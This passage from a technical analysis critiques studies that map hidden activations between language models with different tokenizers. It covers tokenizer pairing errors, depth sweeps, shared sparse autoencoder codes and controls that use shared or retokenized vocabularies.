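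| Llama 3.2 1B into Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | 1.83 |

The correlation is based on very few independent cases. Gorbett and Jana list scores for 18 of the larger pairs, with a correlation of 0.91. Six of these pairs have match rates below 0.25, all with Gemma or Mistral 7B as the target. Among the other twelve, the correlation is only 0.49. Models from one family share a tokenizer, so the match rate takes only seven different values in the whole list, and the reported p-value ($p < 0.001$) greatly overstates the significance.

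The low match rates are also doubtful, because they look like the result of comparing vocabulary entries without converting the markers for a leading space. The window counts in *CSD* imply a rate of around 0.85 for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Changing only the two Qwen3–Gemma values to 0.85 lowers the correlation from 0.91 to 0.69.

With Qwen3 as the source, borrowing ahead affects only about 6% of Gemma's tokens. Even if all of those pairs were completely random, the fitted map would shrink by about 6%, which is far too little to explain the Gemma failures, where fluent text turns into gibberish.

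One exception is if the tokenizer software reported Gemma's end offsets one character too high, because the rule would then pair nearly every Gemma token with the source token after its true partner. Offsets one character too low would have almost no effect. Gorbett and Jana don't report comparing the text of their pairs, so the first error remains possible.

Different next-token targets are a more likely explanation, since a final state is mostly a prediction in the model's own vocabulary. But two rows of the table show that something else matters too. Apertus uses practically the same tokenizer as Mistral NeMo, so Qwen2.5 7B into Apertus and Qwen2.5 14B into NeMo have the same pairing errors and the same vocabulary mismatch. Yet they score 3.94 and 1.86. A weak source isn't the reason, because the failing pair, Qwen2.5 14B into NeMo, has the larger Qwen model as its source. NeMo must be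 a difficult target for some other reason, and the large Gemma models may be as well.

The experiment can't separate pairing error from real model differences for Gemma, because the 12B and 27B models are used only as targets. The only Gemma source is the 270M model, which also fails when mapped into the larger Gemma models, where the tokenizer is identical. Mapping Llama 3.2 1B into Llama 3 8B fails in the same way, so small sources do badly even with perfect pairs.

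By contrast, using Gemma as the target barely lowered accuracy on MMLU. Qwen2.5 7B answered 70 of 100 questions correctly by itself and 68 when its states went through the output layer of Gemma 3 270M. Gemma answered 22 by itself. So an affine map can carry Qwen's answer into Gemma's output layer even when the match rate is low. MMLU needs only one letter, whereas the instruction test needs up to 128 good tokens in a row, and each mistake becomes part of the text that later tokens are predicted from.

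### A depth sweep that skips the remaining layers

To find where in the network the models are compatible, Gorbett and Jana also fitted maps between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B at several depths and tested each map on 100 MMLU questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Depth of the mapped states | Qwen into Llama | Llama into Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter, half or three quarters of the way up | 0 | 0 |
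| Just before the last layer | 67 | 0 |
| After the last layer | 70 | 58 |

They conclude that linear compatibility exists only in the last one or two layers and is a property of the models' outputs, not a sign of shared reasoning.

The test doesn't support this, because the mapped state goes straight to the target's output layer. Gorbett and Jana describe no step that runs the target's remaining layers. A map into layer 16 of Llama produces, at best, a good approximation of Llama's layer-16 state, but the output layer was trained on layer-32 states. Llama's own layer-16 state might also score 0%, and the test has no control to rule that out.

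An experiment on two other models shows how much the missing layers matter. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) connected Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, a transformer, with RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model that carries a running state of fixed size instead of looking back at earlier positions. Both have 32 layers. Sending Pythia's state after five layers directly to its output layer gave a score of 26.8% on school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%. Mapping the same state into RWKV and running RWKV's remaining 27 layers gave 62.2%. RWKV alone scores 61.8%.

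Gorbett and Jana also report that the ridge residual reaches "machine epsilon", about $10^{-12}$, at every depth, and that the middle layers fit the training pairs to machine precision. That can't be the error on the activations. Each target coordinate has about 1.55 million equations, one per token pair, and about four thousand adjustable numbers, so an exact fit would require one model's activations to be an exact affine function of the other's. The training loss in their own learning curves, for Olmo 3 7B into Llama 3 8B, is clearly above zero. The residual probably measures how closely the computed $W$ satisfies the ridge formula, which a good solver satisfies to rounding error for any data, including pairs matched at random.

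So the sweep leaves the middle layers untested, but other work suggests that they map quite well. Chen and colleagues stitched mainly between middle layers and ran the rest of the target model, but only within model families. Ognev and colleagues compared two depths across four families, using the same training setup. Their shared code, described below, explained 65.2% of the variance in another model's activations at about half depth and 60.2% at about 85% depth.

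The last layers are still hard to interpret, even in this test. The 0% for Llama into Qwen just before the last layer may only mean that Qwen's last layer changes the state a lot.

### A shared code on the same positions

Ognev and colleagues' SharedSAE is a better place to look for the effect of pairing, because they aligned their positions carefully. They compared two ways of predicting one model's residual stream from another's. The first uses ridge maps, and the second encodes the source activation with the shared autoencoder, keeps up to 128 features and decodes them into the target model.

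This shared code explained 72.6% of the variance on average, compared with 61.0% for the ridge maps. It explained more than the ridge maps for all twelve ordered pairs, by 8.5 to 17.9 percentage points.

Both methods used the same pairs for fitting and testing, so wrong pairs can't explain the gap between them. At least some of what the ridge maps missed was available in the source activations. Because the code is non-linear, this looks like evidence for the fourth cause.

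However, the comparison favours the shared code. Ognev and colleagues rescale it at every position using the size of the target model's own code, which is not available to a ridge map. In an earlier, smaller run, using one learned scale per model instead lowered the variance explained from 60.2% to 54.5%. A similar drop here would halve the average lead. The loss was concentrated on Gemma, whose activations are on a very different scale from the others, so the ranking could reverse for some pairs that involve it. In their standard cross-model score, the target model also helps determine which 128 features to keep.

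A separate test avoids both advantages. Only one model chooses the features, each pair of models has a fixed scale instead of the rescaling, and the decoded activation replaces the target's own. The score is 1 if the target predicts the next token as well as before and 0 if it does no better than with the average activation. Codes from another model scored 0.94 on average, against 0.95 to 0.97 for the target's own code. However, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions roughly doubled, which is a larger change than the scores suggest.

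These results limit how much damage the pairing can have done. Suppose, as a worst case, that every window with several tokens had a completely unrelated partner, in training and in testing. The mispairing rate would be 0.07, since 93% of the windows are single tokens in every model, and the formula derived earlier, $(1-e)^2 R$, turns the measured 0.610 into

$$R = \frac{0.610}{0.93^2} \approx 0.705$$

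Even a pairing error rate of 0.10, which leaves room for errors from ignoring whitespace, raises the estimate only to 0.753. So at least about a quarter of the variance would still be missing with perfect pairs. But the formula assumes random errors, and consistent errors could also have affected the 0.610.

SharedSAE also weakens the tokenizer explanation for Gemma's failures. Codes from the other three models explained 78 to 79% of the variance in Gemma 3 1B, compared with 73 to 75% for the other cross-model directions, so Gemma's tokenizer doesn't make its states incomparable with those of other families. The large Gemma models could behave differently, and so could the last layer, since these activations come from earlier in the model.

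### Two families with one tokenizer

The cleanest control uses models from different families that share a tokenizer. Pairing is then exact, so any shortfall must come from different features or from non-linearity. Kotama and colleagues used such a pair, Pythia and RWKV, which both use the GPT-NeoX-20B tokenizer. The two models also have activations of the same length and were pretrained on the same corpus, so conditions were unusually favourable.

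They fitted affine maps at five depths and compared them with a non-linear adapter. The table shows the variance explained on held-out positions.

| Direction | Affine map | Non-linear adapter |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV into Pythia | 0.487 | 0.558 |
| Pythia into RWKV | 0.535 | 0.576 |

About half the variance is unexplained even when every pair is correct. These scores are lower than the 0.610 between models with four different tokenizers, so a score of 0.5 or 0.6 is not a sign of bad pairing. The two experiments used different models and very different amounts of data, though. Kotama and colleagues fitted each affine map on 50,400 positions, about twelve per source coordinate. By the earlier estimate, sampling noise with that much data lowers the score of an unpenalised fit by about 0.04.

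The same shortage of data makes the adapter's advantage hard to interpret. It gained 0.071 in one direction and 0.041 in the other, but it had trained on about 232,000 positions, so part of the gain may come from the extra data. However, a single adapter was used for all 32 layers, which must have reduced its gain. Non-linearity probably accounts for only a few points of variance here.

A difference of a few points can matter a great deal for a task. Replacing the adapter with the affine map lowered scores on two sets of science questions by 8 to 23 points when mapping RWKV into Pythia. When mapping Pythia into RWKV, the scores differed by at most 3.4 points. *BridgeKV* (2026) found that the type of map had a modest effect when mapping keys and values from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 1B, which also share a tokenizer. On questions about stories, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with a reference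 answer, a linear map reached 64.4, an ordinary small neural network 64.8, and a linear map with a non-linear correction 67.0.

Kotama and colleagues also tested their trained adapter on shuffled pairs, and the variance explained fell from 0.561 to −0.592 and from 0.592 to −0.609. This fits the earlier formula for mispaired test data, by which a good map tested on unrelated pairs should score about $-R$, because its predictions vary as much as before but no longer match the targets. A strongly negative score therefore suggests that the map is sound and the test pairs are wrong, while a score near zero suggests that the map was fitted on wrong pairs.

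Gorbett and Jana's list contains the same kind of control. Mistral NeMo into Apertus, which share a tokenizer, scored 4.35. NeMo into Llama 3 8B scored 4.21 and NeMo into Qwen2.5 14B scored 4.13, although the tokenizers in those pairs agree on only about two thirds of tokens. Exact pairing seems to make very little difference there.

### One model, two ways of cutting the text

Busigin and Pinter kept the features fixed in their single-word test by running one model on two tokenizations of the same text. Jain, Day and Can (2026) did the same for whole prompts in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*.

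One experiment tested OLMo 2 7B at many points during pretraining on programming problems in which each token had a 50% chance of being split at random into shorter tokens. It measured how far the splitting moved the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. The average shift shrank as training went on in every layer tested except the last, where it grew. So in the earlier layers, the model learns to give similar states to different splits of the same text, though the difference never disappears.

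The growth in the last layer, where Gorbett and Jana fitted their maps, may come from a change of scale rather than from tokenization. Jain and colleagues note that this layer's state differs from the one before it only by a normalisation step, and they report absolute distances, which depend on scale. Prompts with typing errors also showed the growth, which suggests that it has little to do with tokenization as such.

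Fitting an affine map between the two sets of states would be more useful than measuring the distance between them, because it would estimate the share of variance that becomes unpredictable when the text is tokenized differently. The map can absorb a shift that is the same for every text, whereas a distance includes that shift in full. Nobody seems to have fitted such a map.

As with Busigin and Pinter's split words, part of the shift may arise only because the model is unfamiliar with the segmentation. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters lost 29.8% of its accuracy on unusual segmentations. After they fine-tuned it on randomly split text, its accuracy on letter-level puzzles hardly changed however finely they split the input. A model fine-tuned this way would be a better subject because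 it would be familiar with both segmentations.

### One model before and after a tokenizer change

A third control could use models converted by cross-tokenizer distillation, such as Gemma 2 2B with Qwen 2's tokenizer. A researcher could fit a map from the original model to the converted one at shared token boundaries. The two models share most of their knowledge, and each has been trained with the tokenizer it uses, so neither processes text split in an unfamiliar way.

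Conversion involves further training, which also changes the features. A second copy, trained for as long on the same text but with the original tokenizer, would show how much of the shortfall comes from training alone. The difference between the two copies would then be the effect of the new tokenizer. No one appears to have tried this control.

### Scores by window length

The easiest control requires no new models. A researcher fits one map and scores it separately on windows with one token in each model and on longer windows. If tokenization is the problem, the map should score much worse on the longer windows.

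Ognev and colleagues have the data for this split but report only something close to it. At each position, each of their four models picks 128 features, and on average all four agree on 59. When positions are grouped by token rarity, kind of content or place in the text, the average stays between 52 and 60. For rare content words, it is about nine tenths of the overall figure. Tokenizers disagree most about rare words, so a large tokenization effect should have been visible there.

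Longer windows contain mostly rare words, names and numbers, which two models may represent differently even when both have them as single tokens. A direct test would therefore have to compare equally rare words, some that both tokenizers keep whole and some that one tokenizer splits. If the split words score lower, the tokenizers are responsible. If both groups score equally badly, the models have learned different things about these words, and a better pairing rule won't help.
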